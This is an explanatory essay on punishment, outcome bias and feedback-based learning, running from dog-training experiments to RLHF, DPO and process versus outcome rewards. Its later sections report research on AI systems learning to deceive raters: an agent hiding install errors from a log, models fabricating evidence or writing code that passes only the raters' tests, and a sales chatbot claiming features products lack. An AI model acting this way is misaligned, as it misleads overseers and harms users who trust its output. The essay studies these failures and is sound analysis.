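Seventeen of the trainers rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as someone teaching an action-signalling learner would. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. This made looping even easier, because the dog could earn praise by walking up and down the path. The other five followed no common pattern, and only one of them gave feedback suited to a reward-maximising dog.

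The second experiment tested whether people would correct this over time. Thirty-seven trainers each taught one dog for eight virtual days and were promised a bonus if it did well in a final test. But the dog's behaviour was scripted. It wandered at random at first, improved steadily, behaved perfectly on the sixth and seventh days, and walked round the loop on the eighth. The trainers' ratings of the dog's ability closely matched the script (an average correlation of 0.93), which shows they were paying attention.

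The trainers gave smaller rewards as the dog improved but did not stop rewarding it. On the eighth day, the loop still earned the dog +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 trainers gave the loop a positive total. The result is weaker than in the first experiment because about a third of the trainers gave feedback that would not have encouraged looping. Ho and colleagues suggest that some trainers were weaning the dog off rewards, which their simple model of signalling doesn't explain.

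### Far-sighted dogs and short-sighted dogs

People might give this kind of feedback because they believe that dogs are short-sighted, rather than because they believe that dogs interpret praise as a message. If γ is zero, a reward-maximising dog repeats whatever just brought it praise, so praising each correct step trains it well. Either belief would therefore lead trainers to produce the same positive cycles.

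Ho and colleagues recognised that the two learners can differ only if the dog cares about later rewards, so in the first experiment they asked the trainers about this. Ninety-two per cent said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four words of praise to nothing. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because a trainer may think that a dog would enjoy that sequence without thinking that the dog could plan a walk through the garden to get it.

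The 2019 experiments provide a better test. In the last set, people trained virtual dogs that actually learned from their feedback. Some dogs ran on algorithms that maximised reward, and others on an algorithm that treated feedback as a signal. A trainer who watches a dog walk in circles for praise has good evidence that it isn't short-sighted, and should start cutting the rewards it gets along the way. Ho and colleagues report that people were strongly biased towards using feedback as communication in all three sets of experiments.

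This matters for the teaching account because punishing outcomes makes the most sense for a learner like the short-sighted dog, which learns without knowing what the teacher wants. If people expect learners to interpret their feedback, they have a different kind of learner in mind. But people in the experiments gave feedback deliberately, after reading instructions about training. Someone who shouts at a careless driver may have no theory of how drivers learn.

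### Praise that stops

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that learners are right to interpret feedback from people, because it differs from the rewards and punishments of the natural world. This is separate from the claim that people teach as though learners interpret their feedback.

They start with an organism that finds honey rewarding and stings painful because sugar and venom have reliable effects on survival. It then has to learn which actions lead to honey and which to bees, and value those actions accordingly. If the local grocery stops selling honey, the value it places on going there should fall, because continuing to go would waste its time.

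Ho and colleagues illustrate how praise differs with the example of Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing in short, clear sentences. They expect Allen to go on writing this way after he graduates and the mentor stops reading his work, because he himself has come to find clear sentences satisfying. If he had instead learned from praise as the model-free delivery driver learned from quiet mornings, being praised twenty times would have raised the stored value of writing clearly to the same 8.8. Twenty unpraised pieces of writing after graduation would then have lowered it to about 1.1, leaving him little reason to write clearly.

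Another of their examples is Maria, a toddler struggling to open a box. Her mother smiles at her efforts but then has to leave. Maria keeps trying and eventually opens it. She learned from the smile that she was on the way to succeeding. If she had wanted only smiles, her best strategy would have been to keep almost opening the box, for the same reason that Fido's is to stay outside the house.

In reinforcement learning terms, Ho and colleagues propose that a learner should treat people's feedback as information about *value*, the rewards that an action will lead to, rather than as another *reward* to collect. The mother knows where Maria's efforts are leading, so Maria can learn from her without discovering everything by trial and error.

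Ho and colleagues think this explains why applying the psychology of animal learning to social life so often disappointed researchers. In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists tried to explain children's upbringing as conditioning, but later turned to other explanations such as observation and instruction. Biologists looked for animals that reward and punish each other and found surprisingly few, even though animals learn readily from other rewards and punishments. Programs often unlearned what people had taught them through reward and punishment.

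The argument works best when the teacher knows more than the learner and wants the learner to do well, as Maria's mother does. But the thief in Morris and colleagues' simulations already knows exactly what he gains by stealing, and his victim isn't trying to help him. He learns nothing new about the value of the stolen goods from being punished. Punishment deters him only because it makes stealing unprofitable. Ho and colleagues accept that punishments also work as incentives, so people presumably learn in both ways. The message matters more than the incentive for people who don't yet know what they did wrong, and less for those who know and don't care.

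### Punishments that do no harm

If punishment is a message, it should be able to work without hurting anyone. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, by Sarin, Ho, Martin and Cushman, tests whether people think so. An earlier summary of their experiments, *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?*, contrasts this idea with the usual model of punishment as a loss that the punisher imposes on the target.

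In the first experiment, people expected harmless punishments that clearly conveyed a message to be as effective as harmful ones. In the second, people consistently preferred the harmless punishments in some situations. In the third, people readily looked for and inferred the message in a punishment. In the fourth, people expected a punishment to teach more when its target could easily see what the punisher meant by it.

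A punishment that only made the learner worse off would not need to be easy to understand. For a reward-maximising learner, a $50 fine is worse than a $10 fine whether or not the learner knows what the punisher is thinking, so clarity would make little difference unless it helped the learner see which action the fine was for. The results also suggest why someone might prefer a pointed gesture to an equally severe but random act of revenge. Keying a rival's car, an example from *Social is special*, does harm without words, but the rival has a fair chance of working out the reason.

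However, these experiments measured people's expectations about learning, which may be wrong. Nobody had to change a habit after a harmless punishment. People asked to imagine a punishment may also imagine a target who wants to behave well and needs only a reminder. The claim that harmless punishments work as well as harmful ones would be more convincing if they also stopped the thieves in the stealing game, who do better by ignoring any message that doesn't affect their payoffs.

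### What onlookers conclude

Other drivers who hear about a sentence like Peter's don't feel the punishment, so they can learn from it only by interpreting it. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) propose that onlookers infer both how wrong the act was and what kind of person or institution is punishing it, at the same time.

The experiments in MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025) used imaginary villages where authorities punished people for acts with no obvious counterpart in real life, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already thought about, say, theft. The researchers could then tell participants how wrong the act seemed, how severe the punishment was, or whether the person punished was an ally or a competitor of the authority. Before and after seeing the punishment, participants rated how wrong the act was, how much the authority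 cared about justice, how selfish the authority was, and whether it was biased for or against the person.

The researchers' model assumes that an authority chooses a punishment to achieve its goals, weighing the harm to the target, the costs or benefits to itself, and how well the punishment fits the offence. An onlooker uses the punishment to infer the authority's motives and how wrong the act was. The model predicted participants' ratings well, and what participants learned depended on what they already believed.

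A much simpler version, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose a just authority punishes harshly 90 per cent of the time if an act is wrong and 10 per cent of the time if it isn't. An unjust authority punishes harshly half the time whether or not the act is wrong, depending on whom it likes. Two onlookers both think the authority has a 50 per cent chance of being just, but they disagree about whether the act was wrong. They then see the authority punish it harshly.

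| Probability, before and after | Onlooker who thinks the act is probably wrong | Onlooker who thinks it is probably harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The act is wrong | 80% → 90% | 20% → 37% |
| The authority is just | 50% → 60% | 50% → 34% |

The onlooker who disapproved of the act now trusts the authority more, while the other has learned a little about the act but trusts the authority less. Suppose the authority then harshly punishes a new act that both onlookers think has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong. The first will raise that estimate to 74 per cent and the second to 64 per cent. They now disagree about an act they had agreed on, though they saw the same events and both reasoned correctly.

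Radkani and colleagues found this kind of polarisation in their model and experiments. They also found that participants with more authoritarian attitudes tended to judge the punished acts as more wrong and the authorities as more just. According to MIT's account, Saxe advises people who punish to appear to care about the offender's future and to keep the punishment in proportion to the offence. She adds that this may fail if people already strongly believe the punisher is unjust.

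These experiments measured beliefs, so they don't show how onlookers would behave afterwards, and they didn't test accidents. Still, they identify a risk in punishing accidents. An onlooker who thinks the punished person did nothing wrong may take the punishment as evidence that the punisher is a bully, and then give less weight to the next penalty. This risk doesn't arise with the simple learner in the earlier calculations, which treats a penalty for bad luck as noise.

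### Spilled milk

In later work with Ho, Martin and Sarin, Cushman still assumes that people punish in ways that suit learners, but the learner now tries to work out what the punisher means, and a frown may be enough for that. This leaves less reason to punish accidents, because such a learner could respond just as well to a warning before anything goes wrong.

Cushman suggested a reason in an interview for The World's *Whether you make the right choice or the wrong choice* (2015). His example is a daughter, too young to talk, who spills a glass of milk on the carpet. He thinks the instinct to punish accidents may have evolved before language, when people could show what they didn't want only by waiting for it to happen and reacting.

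This argument is stronger than it may seem. Suppose the girl is carrying a full glass of milk across the carpet while watching the cat, and her father frowns at her. She can't tell whether he objects to the glass, the cat or walking about. If he frowns just after the milk has spilled, she can guess. The accident draws the attention of both teacher and learner to the same thing, which is what the darts player needed. A learner who understands how milk gets spilled can also start holding the glass more carefully after one accident, while a model-free learner might need dozens.

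On the communicative view, punishing outcomes can make sense, but mainly for learners who don't already know that the outcome is bad. The toddler doesn't know that milk ruins carpets, and the neighbour who plays the piano doesn't know about the baby. But Peter knew before he started the car that killing a child would be terrible. Language also removes most of the need to teach through accidents, since a parent can tell an older child to use both hands. If Cushman's suggestion is right, much of modern moral luck is left over from conditions in which punishing accidents was more useful for teaching.

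The communicative view also implies that people should go easier on someone who plainly understands what he did wrong. People do console Williams's distraught driver, but perhaps only because he was not at fault. A better test would use a careless driver and vary whether he already understood his mistake. His understanding should reduce the punishment a great deal if people punish accidents to send a message, but less if they punish to create an incentive, particularly because drivers can fake remorse.

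The size of Peter's punishment is even harder to explain. A frown is enough to tell a toddler about the carpet, and a message about drunk driving doesn't obviously require a fifteen-year sentence. Perhaps severity is part of the message, since a harsher punishment usually suggests a worse offence. But then the difference between Hal's and Peter's punishments is misleading, because they committed the same offence. Onlookers who know that sentences depend on results might not be misled, but they would learn only that a dead child is worse than a damaged tree. Those who take each sentence as a judgment of the driving would learn from Peter's that drunk driving is a grave crime and from Hal's that it warrants a $250 fine. They would get the second lesson more often, because far more drunk drivers end up like Hal than like Peter.

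## Machine learners and what their raters can see

People who are punished have to work out what the punishment means. An engineer decides this in advance for a machine learner by choosing the algorithm, so the same praise and scolding can produce quite different behaviour under different algorithms. But raters penalise only the harm they know about, and no algorithm can recover what they never saw.

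### Reward, label or comment

The simplest algorithms treat feedback as reward, a quantity for the learner to collect, so engineers can use ordinary reinforcement learning. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) mentions some success with a prosthetic arm and with a program that learned from users of an online chat room. But trainers have to make sure the learner can't exploit their praise, as a dog does when it walks in circles to get biscuits.

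Other algorithms treat feedback as a label that marks an action as right or wrong. One of these, Policy Shaping, uses each label as evidence about which behaviour the trainer wants, much as Ho and colleagues' action-signalling learner does. If a trainer labels actions correctly 80 per cent of the time and the learner starts with a 50 per cent probability that an action is right, two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones raise that probability to 94 per cent.

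This assumes that a trainer would give the same action the same label on the first day and the hundredth. MacGlashan and colleagues doubted this and proposed that people's feedback reflects whether an action was better or worse than what the learner usually does. A tennis coach, for example, might praise a beginner for a serve that she would criticise in a professional.

### A detour by three dogs

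To test this, MacGlashan and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. They told each trainer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. Bad dogs walked straight through the green tiles, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest route that avoided them. After every step, the trainer gave feedback on a slider from −50 (harshest punishment) to +50 (greatest reward).

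Each dog made three walks. On the first two it behaved as the trainer expected, but on the third every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the responses to the first step of that walk, which was the same for all the dogs.

They suggest that people's feedback resembles what computer scientists call the *advantage function*:

advantage of an action = value of the action − average value of what the policy would do in that state

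Suppose the shortest route is worth 10, the detour 6 and the walk through the green tiles 0. (These values are made up.) The last column of the table shows the advantage of the detour for each dog.

| Dog's first two walks | Mean response | Median response | Advantage of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 6 − 0 = +6 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 6 − 10 = −4 |

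Trainers tended to praise the detour when the dog had previously behaved badly and to punish it otherwise. An algorithm that treated these responses as fixed labels would wrongly infer that the trainers disagreed about the detour.

The trainers' feedback only roughly fits the advantage function, however. The function predicts no response to a dog that repeats its behavior and the harshest response to a good dog that gets worse. But the trainers were at least as hard on the alright dog, perhaps because it had already taken the detour twice and hadn't improved.

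The advantage function also explains why trainers praise less over time. As a learner comes to choose a good action every time, the action's advantage over its usual behaviour falls to zero. Ho and colleagues' trainers reduced their rewards as their dogs improved, which the simple signalling model could not explain.

### Learning from comments

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm for such feedback and named it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It repeats three steps:

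1. The learner picks an action according to the probabilities in its policy.
2. The trainer responds with a number, which is positive if the action was better than usual and negative if it was worse.
3. The learner updates its policy: change in policy = learning rate × feedback × direction of the act.

COACH uses the policy-gradient update from the theory of punishing harm or risk, with the trainer's feedback in place of the penalty. Similar algorithms normally need a second component, the critic, to estimate how much better than usual an action was, but in COACH the trainer provides that estimate.

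MacGlashan and colleagues show that the learner will reach a policy that no small change could improve, provided that the average feedback for each action equals the action's value minus an amount that is the same for every action in that state. Luck makes the updates more variable, but it averages out, so a trainer who responds to it can still meet this condition. The condition fails if the trainer's errors consistently favour one action over another.

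The researchers tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. People respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, so the algorithm applied feedback to the action taken six steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. For ordinary feedback, the weight halved about every half second. For a special large reward, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so a single reward could reinforce a long sequence of actions.

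With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. An older algorithm called TAMER, which predicts the trainer's feedback and chooses the action with the highest prediction, learned only the three simplest. Rewards could also make TAMER unlearn a behaviour. In one test, the trainer used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still near a ball. When the trainer later gave a single reward for this, it was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so TAMER lowered its prediction and the robot drove off. These results are encouraging for COACH, but the trainer was one of the researchers and the comparison involved a single robot.

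Engineers now train language models mainly on comparisons. A rater who compares two answers to the same question usually doesn't know how the model answered last month, so the choice can't depend on the model's history as the dog trainers' feedback did. In the common form of RLHF, the algorithm estimates how much better than usual an answer scored. But it also maximises the reward model's score, so the language model could again learn to exploit flaws in it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the newer methods that skip the reward model, makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, relative to the model's starting point.

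### A rater who sees only the log

All these methods depend on what the raters observe. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a package that needs them. The rater sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, so that any error appears in the log, or it can add a command that hides error messages.

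Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses a further r because the rater dislikes concealment. Complete success therefore scores 11, an open failure scores −4, and a hidden failure scores −4 − r.

If the log shows only that the drivers are in place, the agent may have stopped there, which is worth 1, or it may have hidden a failure. A rater who thinks that a hidden failure has probability h will value this log at

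(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

This is higher than −4, the value of an open failure, whenever h is less than 5/(5 + r). If r is 1, the threshold is 83 per cent, so a rater who is 80 per cent sure that the agent hid a failure will still prefer the suspicious log to an honest error message.

Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time, that h is also one half, and that r is 1.

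| Policy | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF will select the policy that hides errors. Lang and colleagues confirmed this with simulated raters. They call it *deceptive inflation* because the policy makes the rater overestimate it.

A more suspicious rater can cause a different problem. If CUDA installs only one time in ten, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a rater who is 90 per cent sure that a short log hides a failure will value stopping at −4.4. Trying CUDA openly is worth −2.5 on average, so RLHF selects that, and the agent makes a nearly hopeless attempt just so the rater can see that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. They prove that, if each situation always looks the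 same to the rater, any policy that RLHF wrongly selects over the best one must have at least one of these two problems.

An algorithm can sometimes correct for this if it is given information about what the raters saw and believed. In four simulated tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version with this information found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three successes to luck. In the fourth test, a successful installation looked the same to raters whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so it was impossible to tell from their choices which they preferred.

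### When harm can be hidden

Punishing harm has the advantage that a faked brake check doesn't make the brakes work. This advantage depends on the harm coming to light. If an act causes harm with probability p, the rater notices the harm with probability v, and the penalty is C, then

average penalty = C × p × v

If v is the same for every act, all the penalties shrink in proportion, and the safer act still has the lower average penalty. In the earlier example, the average penalties were 1 for careful trips and 5 for careless ones. If careless drivers can hide half the harm they do, their average falls to 2.5, which weakens the lesson. If they can hide more than four fifths, careless trips have the lower average penalty.

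Penalising visible harm gives a noisy but unbiased signal only if raters are equally likely to notice harm whatever the learner does, or if they correctly adjust for the difference. Otherwise the signal is biased, and a strong enough bias teaches the learner to prefer the more harmful action. More trials then reinforce that preference. Raters could multiply the penalty by five for harm they notice only a fifth of the time, but they would have to know how much harm they were missing.

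Sentencing drivers by outcome creates the same temptation. Peter faces years in prison, so he has a stronger reason to drive away from the scene than Hal, who faces a $250 fine.

Learners may even hide harm that was never their fault. In an example from Lang and colleagues, given here with made-up values, some jobs start badly by chance (worth −10) and others start well (worth 2). The rater can't see how a job started. After a bad start, the agent can take a useful extra step worth 2, but this reveals the bad start, because jobs that start well never include the step. The total is then −8, and the rater scores it correctly. If the agent skips the step, the true total is −10, but a rater who thinks both kinds of start are equally likely will score it −4. Because −4 is a higher score than −8, RLHF teaches the agent to skip the useful step and hide its bad luck.

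### Convincing wrong answers

These examples are deliberately tiny, and the agent in them controls what the rater sees. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem with real people who could see the whole output but had little time to check it.

In one task, a language model answered a question about a passage of several thousand words and argued for its answer. The 35 raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could measure how often the raters misjudged the model's work before and after RLHF.

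The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments, and once with one fitted to general preferences from a public chatbot website. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each program, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Training | Rise in raters' approval | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
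|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | up 18.3 points |

The models barely became more correct. When answering questions, they learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. When writing programs, they learned to produce code that was harder to read and that passed the raters' tests but failed more demanding ones. Rewarding true correctness instead raised correctness, while approval rose only slightly or fell. This suggests that the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

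Wen and colleagues used small models, with about seven billion parameters, and more time would presumably have helped the raters. But the programming result fits the condition about hidden harm well. The raters could see errors on simple inputs but mostly not on difficult ones, so training moved the errors to the difficult inputs.

### Judging after the purchase

If an AI system can sway raters' first impressions so easily, it may be better for raters to see the outcome before they judge. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. Each customer needs a certain feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and can choose one of three products or buy nothing. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but the customer has to ask the chatbot about them.

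Another language model played the customers and judged the conversations. It compared two conversations either without information about how the purchases had turned out (immediate feedback) or after receiving the simulated result, such as whether the television met the requirement (hindsight feedback). For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons and used them to train chatbots with both ordinary RLHF and DPO.

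The score for the customer's real benefit was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. A customer who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

In the simulations, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback received almost perfect ratings, 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average benefit was −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the chatbot was trained on hindsight feedback instead, its rating was 0.41 and the benefit was +0.18.

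The researchers then had 200 people use two of the trained chatbots through prepared questions and replies. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
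| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally before they learned the result, so their first impressions gave almost no sign of which one was misleading them.

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight would help even with an inaccurate simulator. A chatbot can change what a customer expects from a television but not what the simulator shows about it, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. Customers still benefited (+0.12) when the researchers used the chatbot's own, weaker model as the simulator, which supports this argument. As before, a signal can be fair despite large errors, as long as the errors don't depend on what the learner does.

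Raters judging in hindsight can also miss problems if they don't learn all the facts. One chatbot trained on hindsight ratings told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The customer learned only that the $950 machine had the racks, and so had no reason to complain. When the researchers showed raters all the facts, the ratings matched the real benefit.

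### Forecasts and luck

Hindsight made these raters better judges, but it made the students in Baron and Hershey's experiments worse ones, because only the raters learned something relevant from the result. Liang and colleagues' simulated products have fixed features that the chatbot could see all along, so a bad purchase is good evidence of bad advice. Baron and Hershey's students already knew everything that the doctor or gambler had known, so they could learn from the result only whether the doctor or gambler had been lucky.

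Most real advice falls somewhere between these two. Roughly,

score based on a forecast = true value of the advice + error in the forecast

score based on a result = true value of the advice + luck

Luck averages out when the same advice is used many times, but errors in a rater's forecast may not, and a learner that talks to its raters can make those errors larger. Scoring by results therefore makes more sense for an AI system that trains on thousands of cases than for Peter, who comes before the court once. Hindsight can correct the court's poor estimate of how dangerous his driving was, but the court can't average out his bad luck from a single case.

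Even thousands of cases may not be enough if raters only say which of two results was better. In the delivery driver's choice on a frosty morning, a rater who compares one trip on each road will prefer the hill road whenever there is no crash, which is 98 per cent of the time, although its average value is −10.2 and the long road's is 0. A reward model that is given only the advice, and is fitted to these choices with the RLHF formula, will score "take the hill road" 3.9 points above "take the long road". More comparisons won't correct this, because they record how often raters prefer the hill road but not how bad a crash is. Loewenfeld's model of bonuses predicts the same kind of mistake.

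A simulator can get around this problem by repeating the same morning. If the rater saw the average of 200 simulated trips on the hill road, that road would look worse than the long one about nine times in ten. The simulator would have to get the odds of a crash about right. Liang and colleagues' shopping tasks don't test whether it could, because luck plays little part in them.

### Outcome bias in AI raters

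AI systems now do much of the rating in AI training, as the simulated customers did for Liang and colleagues. If AI raters share people's outcome bias, they may pass it on to the systems they train.

There seem to be few direct measurements of this. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) examines the related question of whether chance affects an agent's next decision through the lessons that language models write. Most tests of AI raters concern other biases. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews work on raters that favour answers because of their order, length, confident style or appeal to authority.

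The standard test that comes closest to measuring outcome bias is for "fallacy oversight", which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes as ignoring errors in reasoning and looking only at whether the final result is correct. The two biases are similar because someone who reaches the right answer by bad reasoning has been lucky. But the test doesn't show whether a rater would judge the same decision differently depending on its result.

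Telling an AI rater to ignore how things turned out may not reduce its outcome bias, judging by research on another bias. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines whether information about an earlier score changes an AI rater's own score. The researchers tried remedies on only one combination of model and task, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect.

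Better models may help, but only up to a point. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a small model changed its verdict 32 per cent of the time when the researchers swapped the order of two answers, while stronger models did so 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Having several AI raters vote helped less than one might expect, because they tended to make the same mistakes. If they also shared an outcome bias, voting wouldn't remove it.

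Researchers could test for outcome bias directly by showing an AI rater a script that deletes old files and an account of what happened when someone ran it. In one version of the account, the folder held nothing important, and in the other it held a customer's records. A rater that keeps no memory between sessions can judge each version as if it were the only one, which a human rater can't do.

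## Language models scored on results or on method

Mathematics is convenient for comparing feedback on results with feedback on method. A computer can check the final answer and a person can check each line of the working, both without waiting for real-world outcomes. Researchers can therefore keep the problems the same and change only whether they score the answer or the working.

### Two days in a day

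In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on school word problems. For outcome feedback, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem, kept those that reached the right answer, and trained the model on them, repeating this over several rounds. For process feedback, they trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people.

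They then counted wrong final answers and mistakes in the reasoning behind right answers. To find the reasoning mistakes, human raters checked 200 solutions with correct final answers from each model.

The two models gave about the same number of wrong answers, but the one trained on outcomes reasoned badly much more often. One problem was to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days. The model found that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied six by two to get the right answer. Outcome feedback rewards this solution as much as one with sound reasoning.

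The researchers also trained reward models to choose the best of the 96 solutions. An *outcome reward model* learns to predict, after each step, whether the final answer will be right. A *process reward model* learns to predict whether the steps so far are correct. The researchers trained theirs on 1,560 solutions in which raters had marked the first serious mistake.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
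|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers, outcome reward model chooses | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, outcome reward model chooses | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, process reward model chooses | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on the outcome reward model's scores | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The first two rows are not fully comparable, because the second model had seen thousands of human solutions and the first had seen only five. After further training on final answers, the second model's wrong answers fell from 22.3 to 20.2 per cent, while its flawed reasoning rose from 11.4 to 12.1 per cent, which could be chance. The raters also disagreed a lot. The 19.8 per cent in the first row would be 7.9 per cent if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7 per cent if one was enough.

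The last row is surprising, because that model was trained without any marks for individual steps. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's predictions agreed with the raters' marks for individual steps 85 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the final-answer labels it was trained on. They suggest that recognising a correct step is easier for such a model than solving the whole problem to check the answer. So feedback on results can teach much about method, as long as good methods and good results go together.

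In mathematics, correct answers and sound reasoning usually go together, since a wrong step tends to spoil the answer. Uesato and colleagues expect mismatches between result and method to be more common in other domains. For example, a model may raise users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them. They therefore recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise.

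### The first mistake

About six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two kinds of feedback with far more data in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to a harder set of problems called MATH. They used the labels to train a process reward model, not the language model that wrote the solutions. The reward model scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct, and the researchers picked the solution with the highest score.

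The process reward model picked correct solutions for 78.2 per cent of the test problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the language model could not have seen, the process reward model picked a right answer 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for an outcome reward model and 61.3 per cent for taking the most common answer.

These two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller but fairer test. They trained small reward models on identical solutions, using their large process reward model in place of human raters. Some small models learned from the large model's score for each step, some from its rating of the whole solution, and others from a check of the final answer. Scores for each step worked best at every amount of data. Checking the final answer worked less well than using the large model's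 rating of the whole solution, because the check accepted right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

To keep the comparison fair, the step scores stopped at the first mistake. Both kinds of feedback therefore give the same information about a correct solution, and process feedback on an incorrect one adds only the location of the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues think this added information explains the advantage of process feedback, because it solves much of the credit assignment problem for the learner.

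A made-up example shows how much the location of an error can matter. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, so that only about 11 per cent of solutions are entirely right. When a learner hears that a solution is wrong, the probability that any particular step was wrong rises only from 20 to 22 per cent, so the learner finds out almost nothing about what to change. On an easier problem, where each step had a 98 per cent chance of being right, the same verdict would raise the probability from 2 to 11 per cent. Outcome feedback is therefore least informative on hard problems, where the learner most needs help.

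The amount of feedback may also explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers. Their raters marked only 1,560 solutions, and Lightman and colleagues' results suggest that a little process feedback works about as well as a lot of outcome feedback.

### Working out the prices from the bill

Outcome feedback, which scores the final answer, nevertheless became common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, says it is usual in mathematics, coding, games and simulations because it is easy to collect wherever a program can check the answer. The overview describes process feedback as more informative but harder to collect, and easier to exploit if its designers specify the wrong thing.

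Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from outcome feedback is not much harder than learning from process feedback. A learner can find a rule for scoring steps so that the step scores in each solution add up to that solution's score, then use those step scores as if a rater had supplied them. Similarly, with enough restaurant bills that show only what each table ordered and the total, you can find a price list that fits the totals and use it to price any dish.

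The theorem depends on three main assumptions:

- The score for the whole attempt is the sum of the true scores for its steps, as a bill is the sum of its prices.
- The data cover the situations and actions that the new policy will meet. You can't learn the price of a dish that nobody ordered.
- The true rule for scoring steps is among those the learner considers.

The error in the learner's estimate of how well a policy will score is then at most about

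H^1.5 × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

up to a constant. H is the number of steps, n the number of scored attempts, N the number of candidate scoring rules, and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy takes some action in some situation more often than the policy that produced the data.

The result is surprising because a learner that sees only scores for whole routes needs data only on the separate steps, not on the exact route the new policy takes. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin at each of 20 steps, these choices didn't affect which situation came next, and the new policy always takes the first action. The new policy takes each of its actions twice as often as the old one did, so C, which measures coverage step by step, is 2. But it takes its whole route 2²⁰, or about a million, times as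 often.

This helps less with language models. A language model's situation is normally the whole text so far, so two different routes never lead to the same situation, and C becomes as large as the figure for whole routes. Outcome feedback may still be only slightly harder to learn from than process feedback, but the guarantee is weak for both. All else equal, doubling the number of steps in a solution may also require eight times as many examples for the same guarantee.

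The assumption about sums matters more for what outcome feedback teaches. If a step's true score measures whether the step makes sense, the face mask solution breaks the assumption, because it gets full marks despite containing a step that deserves none. Jia and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't contradict the finding that training on final answers allows bad reasoning, since it concerns how much data a learner needs when the result fairly summarizes the steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) states that the question of when process feedback helps still lacks a complete theoretical answer, and proposes one.

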